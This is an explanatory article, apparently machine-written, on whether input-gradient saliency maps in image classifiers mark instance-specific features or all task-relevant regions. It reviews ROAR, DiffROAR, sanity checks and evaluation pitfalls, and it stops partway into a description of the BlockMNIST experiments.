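# Do input gradients mark the features behind one prediction, or every feature relevant to the task?

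## What does an input gradient measure, and what is it taken to show?

An input gradient is the derivative of a neural network's output with respect to its input. For an image classifier, it has one value per pixel, which is the rate at which the network's score for a class changes as that pixel gets brighter. Since about 2010, researchers have used input gradients to explain single predictions. They plot the size of the gradient at each pixel as a saliency map and read its bright pixels as the ones behind the network's prediction.

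That reading is disputed. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) reported that in ordinarily trained networks, the bright pixels also cover places where the deciding feature appears in other images of the dataset. They called this effect feature leakage. Their evidence came from fairly small image classifiers of that year.

### From class score to saliency map

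An image classifier takes an input $x$, a list of $d$ pixel values, and computes a raw score for each class. The score for class $c$ is the logit, $f_c(x)$. A last step (the softmax) turns the logits into probabilities, and the class with the highest logit, $\hat y$, is the prediction. The input gradient is

$$\nabla_x f_{\hat y}(x) = \left(\frac{\partial f_{\hat y}}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial f_{\hat y}}{\partial x_d}\right).$$

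Backpropagation, the procedure that works out weight updates during training, also gives the input gradient in a single backward pass, so this takes very little computation.

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues proposed a vector of this sort as an explanation in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009; journal version 2010). They designed the method to show users what mattered in one case, because existing tools ranked inputs for a dataset as a whole, which they called an "ensemble view". They differentiated the class probability, not the logit. In a toy problem where the positive class fills a triangle, both coordinates matter over the whole dataset, but along two of the edges the gradient points almost entirely along the one coordinate that determines the class there.

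In the same paper, Baehrens and colleagues trained a classifier to separate handwritten twos from eights and computed gradients for a smooth stand-in that agreed with it on 98% of the test digits. For one of the twos, the gradient marked blank areas where added strokes would have turned the digit into an eight. This looks odd in hindsight, but they counted it as a success, perhaps rightly, since the digit was a "two" partly because those strokes were missing.

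Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought the idea to deep image networks and gave the saliency map its usual form. They took the gradient of the logit, dropped the sign, and kept the largest value over the colour channels $k$ at each pixel:

$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_{ijk}} \right|.$$

A practical reason to drop the gradient's sign is that it can depend on whether an object is darker or lighter than its background. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a ball, which produces a negative gradient when it is dark on a bright background and a positive one when it is white on a dark background. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) also argues formally that a negative sign need not mean a negative contribution.

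### Linear models and ReLU networks

Simonyan and colleagues justified the map by starting from a linear model, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, in which the size of each weight indicates how important its pixel is to the class. A deep network is not linear, but near any given image a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function whose weights are the input gradient.

A problem with the analogy is that a linear model's gradient is $w$ for every input, so its saliency map is the same for every image. Such a map can describe the model but not what was special about one prediction.

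Networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs) can do better. A ReLU outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. With one hidden layer the logit is

$$f(x) = \sum_k v_k \max(0,\; r_k \cdot x + b_k),$$

where $r_k$ and $b_k$ are the incoming weights and the bias of hidden unit $k$, and $v_k$ is its outgoing weight. Differentiating gives

$$\nabla_x f(x) = \sum_{k \,:\, r_k \cdot x + b_k > 0} v_k\, r_k .$$

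Only active units contribute to the gradient, each adding its weight vector. The image affects the gradient only by determining which units are active. Two images that activate the same units therefore have the same gradient, however different they look, and a pixel with value zero can have as large a gradient as any other. In deeper networks, units switch on and off in the same way at every layer. A ReLU network can therefore produce different gradients for different images, but whether they differ in a useful way depends on the weights.

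### Assumption (A)

To test the usual reading of saliency maps, Shah and colleagues stated it as Assumption (A): "Coordinates with larger input gradient magnitude are more relevant for model prediction." A coordinate is one entry of the input, such as a pixel.

Simonyan and colleagues argued that the pixels with the largest derivatives are the ones that need to change least to affect the score most, and that these pixels can be expected to lie on the object. They then used saliency maps to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet competition, with a top-5 error of 46.4%. Although this was much worse than the winner's 29.9%, their network was trained only on class labels, without object positions, so the maps must carry a good deal of information about where objects are.

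Users mostly want saliency maps to check what a network relied on. Suppose a network labels photographs of boats correctly. Its owner wants to know whether it relied on the boat or on the water, because a network that relies on water will fail on a boat in a car park. If the map is bright on the hull and dark elsewhere, the owner takes this as reassurance that the network relied on the boat. Smilkov and colleagues judged maps by a similar standard. The highlights should fall on the object rather than the background, and in a picture of a monkey with a spoon, the map for "monkey" should highlight the monkey. Shah and colleagues list debugging, medical diagnosis and detecting biased predictions among the uses of such explanations.

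Researchers draw the same kind of inference in their own work. *An empirical study of task and feature correlations in the reuse of pre-trained models* (2025) trained networks on images made of two halves. In one condition, the right half held features useful only for a different task. The paper concluded from maps made with Integrated Gradients, a relative of the plain gradient, that the first network had learned to ignore the right half almost completely.

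The literature still describes the gradient in two incompatible ways. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) presents it as a way to quantify each feature's contribution to the output. *Gradient-based Explanations for Deep Learning Survival Models* (2025) classifies it as a measure of output sensitivity and argues that such methods do not produce actual attributions. *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (2026) also describes it only as a measure of local sensitivity.

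### Three kinds of region

Part of the trouble is that "feature" has two meanings. Shah and colleagues, like much of the attribution literature, use it for a single coordinate, such as a pixel at a fixed position. In ordinary speech, and in the phrase "feature leakage", it suggests a pattern, such as a digit or a beak, whose position can vary from image to image.

Once patterns can move, "relevant" needs splitting up. Take a dataset in which a digit appears in either the top or the bottom half of each image and decides its label, while a strip along the side holds only random specks. For an image with its digit at the top:

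- the digit at the top is the instance-specific signal, the part of this input that carries the information about its label;
- the bottom half is task-relevant too, because it holds the digit in other images, though it tells nothing about the label of this one;
- the strip never carries signal in any image.

Shah and colleagues formalised this by cutting the input into $d$ blocks. With label $y = \pm 1$ and a fixed pattern $u^*$, an example is

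$$x = [\eta g_1,\; \dots,\; y u^* + \eta g_j,\; \dots,\; \eta g_d],$$

where the $g_i$ are random noise vectors, $\eta$ is a small noise level, and chance picks the position $j$ from the first half of the blocks. Block $j$ is the instance-specific signal, the rest of the first half is task-relevant but empty this time, and the second half is noise in every example.

A saliency map could therefore separate the places that sometimes matter from those that never do, but fail to separate the signal in this image from places that hold signal only in other images. The boat owner needs a map that makes both distinctions. A map that highlights the water because other boats in the training set were photographed from a different angle would be badly misleading about this photograph.

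### The question in two coordinates

Let the score be $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$ and the input $(1, 0)$. The gradient is $(1, 1)$, so the saliency map is equally bright at both coordinates. But the whole score of 1 comes from $x_1$, because $x_2$ is 0.

Suppose the dataset also contains $(0, 1)$, and we add a third coordinate that the function ignores. The gradient becomes $(1, 1, 0)$. It correctly leaves out the coordinate that never matters, but it doesn't show which of the other two mattered here. The derivative is still correct, since raising $x_2$ by 0.1 would raise the score by 0.1. It measures the score's sensitivity to a change in a coordinate, which differs from that coordinate's contribution to the score.

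It would be too quick to conclude that gradients must behave this way. Consider

$$g(x) = 2\max(0,\, x_1 - \tfrac12) + 2\max(0,\, x_2 - \tfrac12).$$

On inputs whose coordinates are all 0 or 1, $g$ and $f$ both give 0 at $(0,0)$, 1 at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and 2 at $(1,1)$. But at $(1,0)$ the second unit of $g$ is off, so its gradient is $(2, 0)$, which correctly marks only the first coordinate as responsible for the output. Two networks can thus give identical scores on every image they are shown and still have different saliency maps, because the gradient also depends on how the function behaves between the data points. Training determines which of the two functions a network resembles, and its accuracy doesn't reveal which one that is.

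### Standard and adversarial training

Standard training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss $L$ small on the original data, where the loss measures how badly the network's output fits the label:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta;\, x, y)\big].$$

A network trained this way is a standard model. Standard models are usually fragile. Someone who knows the network can often flip its prediction with a change to the image too small for a person to notice, an adversarial perturbation. Adversarial training builds a defence into the objective. For each example it looks for the worst perturbation $\delta$ within a budget $\epsilon$, and then fits the weights to the perturbed image:

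$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(\theta;\, x + \delta,\, y)\Big].$$

The norm determines what counts as a small change. With $p = \infty$, no single pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$, and with $p = 2$, the Euclidean length of the whole change may be at most $\epsilon$. Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a deep network, so Shah and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes small steps that increase the loss and projects the result back whenever the change exceeds the limit. Networks trained on the resulting images are called adversarially trained, or robust, models.

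### Other attribution methods

An attribution method scores or ranks input coordinates by their supposed importance to a prediction. Most well-known methods began as attempts to fix problems with the plain gradient.

An input gradient can be zero for a feature that the output depends on, a problem called saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero even though $x$ is the only input. To fix this, they propose Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, to the actual input. The attributions then sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property they call completeness. Gradients can also be visually noisy. Smilkov and colleagues found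 that the derivative at a pixel can fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to a person, and their SmoothGrad method averages the derivative over noisy copies of the input.

Occlusion does not require a derivative. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) covered parts of an image and observed the classifier's output.

The last column of the table applies each method to $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$ at $(1, 0)$, with zero as the baseline.

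| Method | What it does | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Differentiates the score | $\partial f / \partial x_i$ | (1, 1) |
| Gradient times input | Weights each derivative by the pixel's value | $x_i \, \partial f / \partial x_i$ | (1, 0) |
| SmoothGrad | Averages gradients over $n$ noisy copies | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} \nabla_x f(x + g_m)$, with $g_m \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$ | (1, 1) |
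| Integrated Gradients | Accumulates gradients from a baseline $x'$ to $x$ | $(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$ | (1, 0) |
| Guided backpropagation | Discards negative values at each ReLU on the way back | $R^{l} = \mathbf{1}[a^l > 0]\, \mathbf{1}[R^{l+1} > 0]\, R^{l+1}$ | No ReLU to act on |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | Shares the score out backwards, layer by layer, in proportion to each unit's input | $R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj} + \epsilon}\, R_j$ | (1, 0) for tiny $\epsilon$ |
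| Occlusion | Replaces a region $S$ by a baseline and records the drop | $f(x) - f(x_{S \to x'})$ | (1, 0) |

In the formulas for guided backpropagation and LRP, $a$ is a unit's activation, $w$ is a weight and $R$ is the quantity passed backwards. The $\epsilon$ in LRP only prevents division by zero and is unrelated to the perturbation budget.

The toy makes the apparently correct $(1, 0)$ entries easy to obtain, because the empty coordinate holds exactly the baseline value. Any method that multiplies by the input gives zero to every pixel coded as zero. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black is zero, such a method will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the network correctly recognises the ball. Several rows of the table are also more closely related than they appear. In ReLU networks without biases, the version of LRP in the table is equivalent to gradient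 times input, a result of Ancona and colleagues that Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) cite in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. These methods remain current. *FaithSCAN* (2026), which detects hallucinated answers to questions about images, uses gradient times input to explain its detector, and *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (2026) describes both that method and Integrated Gradients.

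### Why researchers trusted the plain gradient

By 2018 the plain gradient looked crude because its maps were grainy, while guided backpropagation gave crisp outlines. Adebayo and colleagues overturned that ranking by asking whether a map depends on the network at all. An edge detector, which uses no network or training, produces pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* describes two checks. The model-randomisation check replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down, and compares the maps before and after. The label-randomisation check shuffles the training labels, trains a network until it has memorised more than 95% of them, and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. A useful explanation should change a lot in both cases. The networks were an Inception v3 trained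 on ImageNet and smaller ones trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (items of clothing).

Plain gradients passed the randomisation test, as did Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed, because its maps barely changed even when every weight in the network was random. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients gave mixed results. A bird's outline stayed visible through many stages of randomisation, because both methods multiply the input image into the map, but the pattern of positive and negative values disappeared almost at once. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found that a bird similarly stayed visible in LRP maps.

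Later work weakened the case against the methods that failed. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) observed that when an image holds one centred object, even an untrained network's map may fall on it, so a map that doesn't change may reflect the task rather than the method. They built tasks that avoid this problem. In one, each image contained two photographs in random positions, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation now passed, as did the plain gradient, and after training both methods produced maps that highlighted only the photograph that determined the label. That last result supports the gradient, though the evidence is a set of example pictures.

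In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) challenged how these checks are scored. They proved that SSIM, a common measure of similarity between maps, is very low when the maps are unrelated noise, so a method that returned random noise would do best on the checks. Gradients of ReLU networks statistically resemble noise, which helps them pass. When Binder and colleagues instead occluded the regions that each method ranked highest, guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP beat the plain gradient by a wide margin.

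Even taken at face value, the checks don't distinguish the three kinds of region. Adebayo and colleagues give the linear model as a case where the gradient passes, because the gradient is $w$ and randomising the model changes $w$. But $w$ is the same for every image, so a method can pass both checks with a map that holds no information about the image being explained.

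## In real photographs, do the pixels with the largest gradients carry the most information about the label?

In an ordinary photograph, nobody knows which pixels a network relied on, so there is nothing to check a saliency map against. The usual workaround is to delete the pixels the map ranks highest and measure how much the classifier's accuracy falls. If those pixels mattered, accuracy should fall sharply.

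But a classifier that has never trained on images with missing pixels may fail on them just because they look strange. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant value. A ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, got 76.68% of the intact test images right but only 0.5% of the damaged ones. A new network trained on damaged images got 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still held most of the label information, but the original network couldn't use it.

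### Remove and retrain

Their answer was ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". An attribution method first ranks the pixels of every training and test image. The experimenter replaces the top-ranked fraction $t$ of each image's pixels with the dataset's average colour, trains a new network from random weights on the altered training images, and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy indicates a better ranking.

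Hooker and colleagues first tried this on artificial data with 16 coordinates, four of which held information about the label. They removed the coordinates in the worst possible order, with the informative ones last. Without retraining, accuracy dropped early, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until 75% of the coordinates were gone and only the informative ones remained.

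They then ran ROAR on ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes), removing between 10% and 90% of the pixels and training five networks for each condition. As controls, they also ranked pixels at random and with a Sobel filter, which detects edges; neither ranking uses the network. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than the random ranking on every dataset and at every $t$, and none of them beat the edge filter.

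Shah and colleagues cite this as evidence that gradients are no better than a random ranking. But ROAR's main experiment ranked pixels by the signed gradient, which puts pixels with large negative derivatives near the bottom, whereas Assumption (A) is about the gradient's size. Hooker and colleagues also ranked pixels by the squared gradient, which gives the same order as ranking by size, and all three methods then slightly beat the random ranking.

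Two other methods did much better. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradient over 15 noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad takes the variance over such copies. Both tended to remove whole objects, while the single-gradient methods removed pixels scattered over the picture. Hooker and colleagues couldn't explain why this helped so much.

### Comparing the top of the ranking with the bottom

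Assumption (A) compares pixels with large gradients to pixels with small ones, but ROAR tests only one end of the ranking. Shah and colleagues therefore built DiffROAR, which tests both ends. It keeps a fraction $k$ of the pixels and sets the rest to zero.

Let $A(x)$ be the set of pixels kept in image $x$, and $x^{A(x)}$ the image that results. The predictive power of this choice, for a network architecture $M$, is the best accuracy that any network $f$ of that architecture can reach on such images:

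$$\mathrm{PredPower}_M(A) = \sup_{f \in M} \; \Pr\big[f(x^{A(x)}) = y\big].$$

An attribution method $\mathcal{A}$ gives two such choices, the $k$ top-ranked pixels and the $k$ bottom-ranked ones. DiffROAR is the difference:

$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}_M(\mathcal{A}, k) = \mathrm{PredPower}_M(\mathcal{A}^{\text{top}}_k) - \mathrm{PredPower}_M(\mathcal{A}^{\text{bot}}_k).$$

Nobody can search over all networks, so Shah and colleagues estimate it by retraining:

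1. Train a network on the original images and rank each image's pixels by the size of its input gradient.
2. For a chosen $k$, pick out the top-ranked and the bottom-ranked pixels.
3. Make two new copies of the dataset, one with only the top pixels and one with only the bottom pixels.
4. Train a fresh network of the same architecture on each copy, and subtract the test accuracies.

Suppose the network given only the top 10% of pixels reaches 60% accuracy and the one given only the bottom 10% reaches 65%. DiffROAR is then −5 points, meaning the pixels with the smallest gradients were more informative. A random ranking scores zero on average.

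A high accuracy for the top pixels, such as the 60%, means little without the accuracy for the other pixels, because photographs are so redundant that a random tenth of ImageNet's pixels is enough for over 63%. Hooker and colleagues had this problem with KAR ("keep and retrain"), a variant of ROAR that keeps the top pixels instead of removing them. Its accuracies fell in such a narrow range that they hardly distinguished one method from another. DiffROAR in effect subtracts ROAR's accuracy from KAR's, with the same number of pixels kept in each.

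Small values of $k$ are the most informative, because the top and bottom sets overlap above 50%. At 80% they share three quarters of their pixels, and at 100% both are the whole image, so the score must be zero.

### Results on four datasets

Shah and colleagues used four datasets. SVHN has photographed house numbers, Fashion MNIST has small grey pictures of clothes, and CIFAR-10 has small colour photographs in ten classes. ImageNet-10 groups 80,000 ImageNet photographs into ten broad classes. They trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with two hidden layers on SVHN and Fashion MNIST. An MLP is a plain network in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer. The researchers varied $k$ from 5% to 100% and averaged each score over five runs. They used random rankings and the gradients of linear models as baselines.

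| Dataset | Network | Standard model | Adversarially trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | MLP | Positive at every $k$ below 100% | Higher still, by roughly 10 to 30 points at $k$ = 10% |
| Fashion MNIST | MLP | No better than random at most $k$ | Positive at every $k$ below 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | Negative when $k$ is under about 40% | Clearly positive |
| ImageNet-10 | ResNet18 | Negative when $k$ is under about 40% | Clearly positive |

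The negative scores are surprising because they mean that, for a standard ResNet, a new network learned more from the pixels with the smallest gradients than from those with the largest. Shah and colleagues call this a "gross" violation of Assumption (A). That word seems strong for the size of the effect, since the scales of their plots run from about −5 to 25 points for CIFAR-10 and from about −10 to 20 for ImageNet-10.

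Results for other convolutional networks were less extreme. With 20% of the pixels kept, the standard versions of DenseNet121, InceptionV3 and VGG11 scored about −5, 2 and 1 points, which are better described as close to random than as inverted. After adversarial training with a budget of 6/255 per pixel, scores rose to about 15 points.

That gap between standard and adversarially trained models is the study's most consistent result. It appears on all four datasets and for both kinds of perturbation budget, and it widens as the budget grows. On SVHN, keeping only the 5% of pixels ranked highest by one robust MLP's gradients gave an accuracy about 40 points higher than keeping the 5% ranked lowest. The adversarially trained models were less accurate on ordinary test images, so better classification doesn't explain their better rankings.

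Images of the surviving pixels are consistent with the numerical results. With 15% of pixels kept on ImageNet-10, the images made from a standard ResNet18's largest-gradient and smallest-gradient pixels looked much alike. For a robust ResNet18, the largest-gradient pixels showed the shape of a fruit or the face of a monkey, which the smallest-gradient pixels often left out.

### Variations on the test

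Shah and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 when they changed the learning rate, momentum or weight decay during retraining, and when they filled the removed pixels with random noise instead of zeros.

With the gradient of the loss instead of the logit, standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10 still scored below zero, now for $k$ under about 30%. Adversarially trained ResNets still scored above zero.

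Results changed more when pixels were ranked by signed gradients, $\mathrm{sgn}(x_i)\, g_i$, the derivative $g_i$ multiplied by the sign of the pixel's value. On Fashion MNIST the standard MLP again did no better than random, while robust MLPs scored above zero at every $k$ below 100%. On CIFAR-10 with less than half the pixels kept, a standard ResNet18 did better with signed gradients than with gradient magnitudes, though still not as well as robust models. (A summary claim in the same appendix, that signed gradients fail for robust models too, contradicts the detailed results.) So the sign contains some information that a saliency map omits, at least for standard ResNets.

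Without retraining, the results were inconsistent. Standard ResNets still failed and robust ones still passed, but both kinds of MLP now passed, so a test that skips retraining would have missed the poor result on Fashion MNIST. Shah and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to how much the masked images differ from the original network's training images, especially when few pixels are left.

### Whether a retrained network tells us about the original

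Retraining solves one problem but creates another, because the network evaluated at the end is not the one whose gradients were used to rank the pixels.

Suppose the network that labels photographs of boats relies entirely on the water, and its saliency map correctly ranks the water first and the hull last. A new network trained only on the hulls may learn to recognise boats at least as well as one trained only on the water. DiffROAR would then be zero or negative, even though the map was right about the original network. This can happen because DiffROAR measures how much a new network can learn from the pixels, and the original network may not have used the most informative ones.

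Shah and colleagues call this the major limitation of both ROAR and DiffROAR. In defence, they cite several earlier studies showing that networks of the same architecture tend to learn similar features on different runs. That defence is reasonable when both networks train on the same images, but weaker when one trains on images with most of the pixels deleted, since the deletion may force it to use other features. Hooker and colleagues defend ROAR more narrowly. They argue that if accuracy drops after a removal, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original network. If it doesn't drop, either the pixels were useless or other pixels carried the same information.

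The method can fail completely when features are redundant. Shah and colleagues describe a dataset in which every coordinate is positive for one class and negative for the other. Any single coordinate determines the label, so every ranking scores zero, even a perfectly accurate one. Real photographs are less redundant than this, but the 63.53% from a random tenth of the pixels suggests that their pixels are partly redundant too.

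### Class information in the mask

Deleting pixels leaves a pattern of holes, and the pattern itself can carry information about the label. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of classifying whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution method ranks the object's pixels first, so ROAR leaves a hole where the object was. The new network can then use the position of the hole to answer correctly. Accuracy doesn't fall, so ROAR gives a low score to a method that ranked the right pixels first.

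They worked this out with mutual information, $I(a; b)$, which measures how much knowing $a$ reduces one's uncertainty about $b$. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask of removed pixels and $x'$ the altered image. Then

$$I(x'; C) = \underbrace{I(C; x' \mid M)}_{\text{pixel values}} + \underbrace{I(C; M)}_{\text{mask}} - \underbrace{I(C; M \mid x')}_{\text{correction}}.$$

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can get. The evaluator wants to measure only the first term on the right, which is the information in the remaining pixel values. The last term can offset the mask's contribution, but it is zero if the mask can be recovered from the altered image, as when the removed pixels are all set to a value that occurs nowhere else. Rong and colleagues report that the mask's contribution is significant for popular attribution methods on real data.

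Input gradients seem open to this problem for another reason. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) showed that attribution methods that compute a map for a chosen class, such as SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM, can leak that class and make it look more likely than it is. DiffROAR's gradient is also computed for one class, the one the network predicts. If the network is accurate, that class is nearly always the label, so a mask made from the gradients could reveal the label to the new network.

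The consequences for DiffROAR are harder to work out because both of its datasets have masks. In the left-or-right task, the bottom-ranked pixels avoid the object, so their position reveals the side too. Both new networks would do well, and a perfect map would score about zero. For the score to be negative, the bottom mask would have to reveal more than the top one. The masks alone can't cause this at $k$ = 50%, because they are complements and so hold the same information. However, the negative scores occurred at smaller $k$.

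Shah and colleagues argue that the choice of fill has no effect because they treat images of every class in the same way, and they note that using noise didn't change the results. This addresses the concern about the fill colour but not the one about the mask, because patches of random noise in a smooth photograph also show where pixels were replaced.

Rong and colleagues proposed a repair called ROAD ("remove and debias"), which fills each hole with noisy estimates so that a network can't easily recover the mask. They found that with this change, skipping retraining had little effect on the results and reduced computation by up to 99%. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) instead replaces the removed pixels with those of a clean image, which hold no additional information about the class under test. People use the word "leakage"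 both for class information in the mask, which is a flaw in the evaluation, and for feature leakage, which is an unrelated property of the map.

### The shape of the removed area

A mask's shape affects its ROAR score even when the mask contains no information about the class. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023, revised 2026) compared two kinds of random removal on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs. A retrained network reached 71% accuracy after half of the pixels were removed individually, but 28% after half of the image was removed as a single rectangle. At 90% removal, the figures were 62% and 5%. Because ROAR counts a larger drop in accuracy as evidence of a better explanation, the rectangle would score far better, although neither mask was derived from a network.

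Real attribution maps show the same bias. Song and colleagues blurred the maps of several methods before running ROAR on CIFAR-10, SVHN and CUB-200. Blurring a map can't add information about the network, because it doesn't use the network, but Gaussian blurring lowered the accuracy after retraining, and so improved the ROAR score, in 76 of 81 comparisons. It improved the ROAD score in 78 of 81, so filling in the removed pixels more carefully doesn't remove the bias. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported a similar improvement from smoothing one method's maps on CIFAR-10.

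They also prove that a map can lose all its information about the network and get a better score. Suppose the input is two random bits, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and the label equals $X_1$. The map ranks first whichever bit the model treats as important, which is $X_1$ half the time and $X_2$ half the time. ROAR deletes the first-ranked bit, so the label can still be determined from the remaining bit half the time. If the map is processed so that it always ranks $X_1$ first, it no longer depends on the model, but it gets a better score because ROAR now deletes $X_1$ every time.

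This may explain part of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which removed whole objects. It could also affect DiffROAR scores, because scattered pixels preserve a rough version of the whole picture, unlike a compact area. If a network's largest gradients are bunched together and its smallest ones are spread out, the bottom pixels get an advantage unrelated to their importance. If an adversarially trained model's smallest gradients fill a stretch of background, the top pixels get the advantage instead. Song and colleagues did not test DiffROAR, so the size of this effect on its scores is unknown. The effect would have to be large to account for the 40-point gap on SVHN, but a small one could account for the negative ResNet scores, which are only a few points below zero.

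Researchers still rank methods this way. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of Integrated Gradients that adds an image's broad structure before its fine detail, and reports that this version beats its competitors on ROAR and ROAD. Its maps are less speckled, and Song and colleagues found that both tests reward this kind of difference. Kim and colleagues sensibly added a check that removes no pixels, measuring how often a map's highest point falls on the object. Their method narrowly led on that measure too, scoring 0.669 against the runner-up's 0.648.

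### High-frequency noise from pooling and striding

The negative scores might also come from the way convolutional networks shrink images. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) found that gradient-based maps contain a lot of high-frequency signal, meaning values that jump up and down from one pixel to the next. Methods that only observe a network's outputs, such as occlusion, give smoother maps.

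They traced much of the roughness to max-pooling, which shrinks a layer's output by keeping only the largest value in each small window. On the backward pass, the entire derivative goes to the position that held the largest value and the other positions get zero, which creates a checkerboard pattern. Average-pooling, which spreads the derivative evenly, produces much less of this pattern. Striding, where a filter skips positions as it moves across the image, can cause a similar pattern because neighbouring positions feed into different numbers of outputs.

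In a ResNet50, the gradient's high-frequency power jumped at each max-pooling step, whether or not the network was trained. When Muzellec and colleagues replaced max-pooling with average-pooling, the power curves clearly diverged, so the pattern comes largely from the architecture. They also removed the high frequencies from the gradient and used the rest to predict how the output would respond to small changes in the image. The predictions were nearly as good as with the full gradient, so the fine, high-frequency checkerboard added little.

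If gradient size depends partly on where a pixel falls in a pooling window, then ranking pixels by gradient size is partly arbitrary. That would pull DiffROAR towards zero, and the scores of −5, 2 and 1 for the three other convolutional networks seem consistent with this. The explanation also fits the standard MLP, which has no pooling or striding and scored well on SVHN.

Other results are harder to explain this way. The MLP on Fashion MNIST also has no pooling, yet it did no better than random. Adversarial training turned the ResNets' scores positive without changing their architecture, so downsampling doesn't always lead to a bad ranking. Arbitrary noise should give a score of zero, because it spreads informative pixels evenly between the top and bottom of the ranking. A negative score requires something that favours the bottom, such as stronger noise on uninformative pixels or the effects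 of mask shape.

Shah and colleagues did test one related idea, that the poor gradients are left over from the random starting weights. On all four datasets, the gradients after training were at least ten times larger than those before training and uncorrelated with them. The starting weights are therefore an unlikely cause, but the architecture could still be one, since max-pooling can produce equally rough maps before and after training even if every pixel's value changes.

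Muzellec and colleagues then filtered the gradient, choosing a cut-off frequency for each network and method, which improved every gradient-based method they tried. Their main score measures how the network's confidence changes as pixels appear or disappear in ranked order, without retraining, so it provides little direct evidence about DiffROAR. Computing DiffROAR from filtered gradients, or training the same ResNets with average-pooling and without strides, would be a more direct test. If the negative scores disappeared, downsampling would be the likely cause.

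### Label information and feature leakage

DiffROAR tests whether the top-ranked pixels carry more information about the label than the bottom-ranked ones. By itself, it cannot distinguish a map that marks the instance-specific signal from one that marks every task-relevant region, because the signal always lies within those regions.

In the earlier block data, where the signal sits in one block of the first half, suppose a map marks the entire first half equally in every image. At $k$ = 50%, the top-ranked pixels would always include the signal and the bottom-ranked pixels would contain only noise. The map would score 50 points, the maximum for two equally common classes, despite complete feature leakage. The positive scores of adversarially trained models are therefore good evidence that their largest gradients fall on informative places, but not that those places are informative in the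 particular photograph.

The negative scores of standard ResNets also don't demonstrate feature leakage. A map that marks empty task-relevant places wastes some of its top-ranked pixels, which lowers the score, but marking those places as strongly as the deciding feature would not push it below zero. Shah and colleagues accept that real photographs can't settle the matter, because nobody knows where the deciding feature is, so they turned to images in which they had placed it themselves.

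## What do gradients mark when the location of the signal is known?

Each image in Shah and colleagues' BlockMNIST dataset consists of two blocks of 28 × 28 pixels, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1 from MNIST, and that digit is the label. The other, called the null block, contains the same square with two diagonals in every image. The digit is equally likely to be in the top or bottom block.

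The design copies two properties of photographs. The object that determines the label can appear in different parts of different pictures, and it often shares low-level patterns, such as edges, with the rest of the picture, so those patterns alone don't reveal the label. The null block contains lines instead of plain black so that both blocks have strokes and detecting a stroke isn't enough to classify the image.

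The digit's half is therefore the instance-specific signal, and the other half is task-relevant but empty this time.

### Which block the networks rely on

DiffROAR was limited because the original network might not use the most informative pixels. BlockMNIST largely avoids this problem, because the digit is the only source of label information. Standard and adversarially trained models both reached 99.99% test accuracy, which is impossible without using the digit. When Shah and colleagues set every pixel of the null block to zero, the predictions stayed the same for almost every image.

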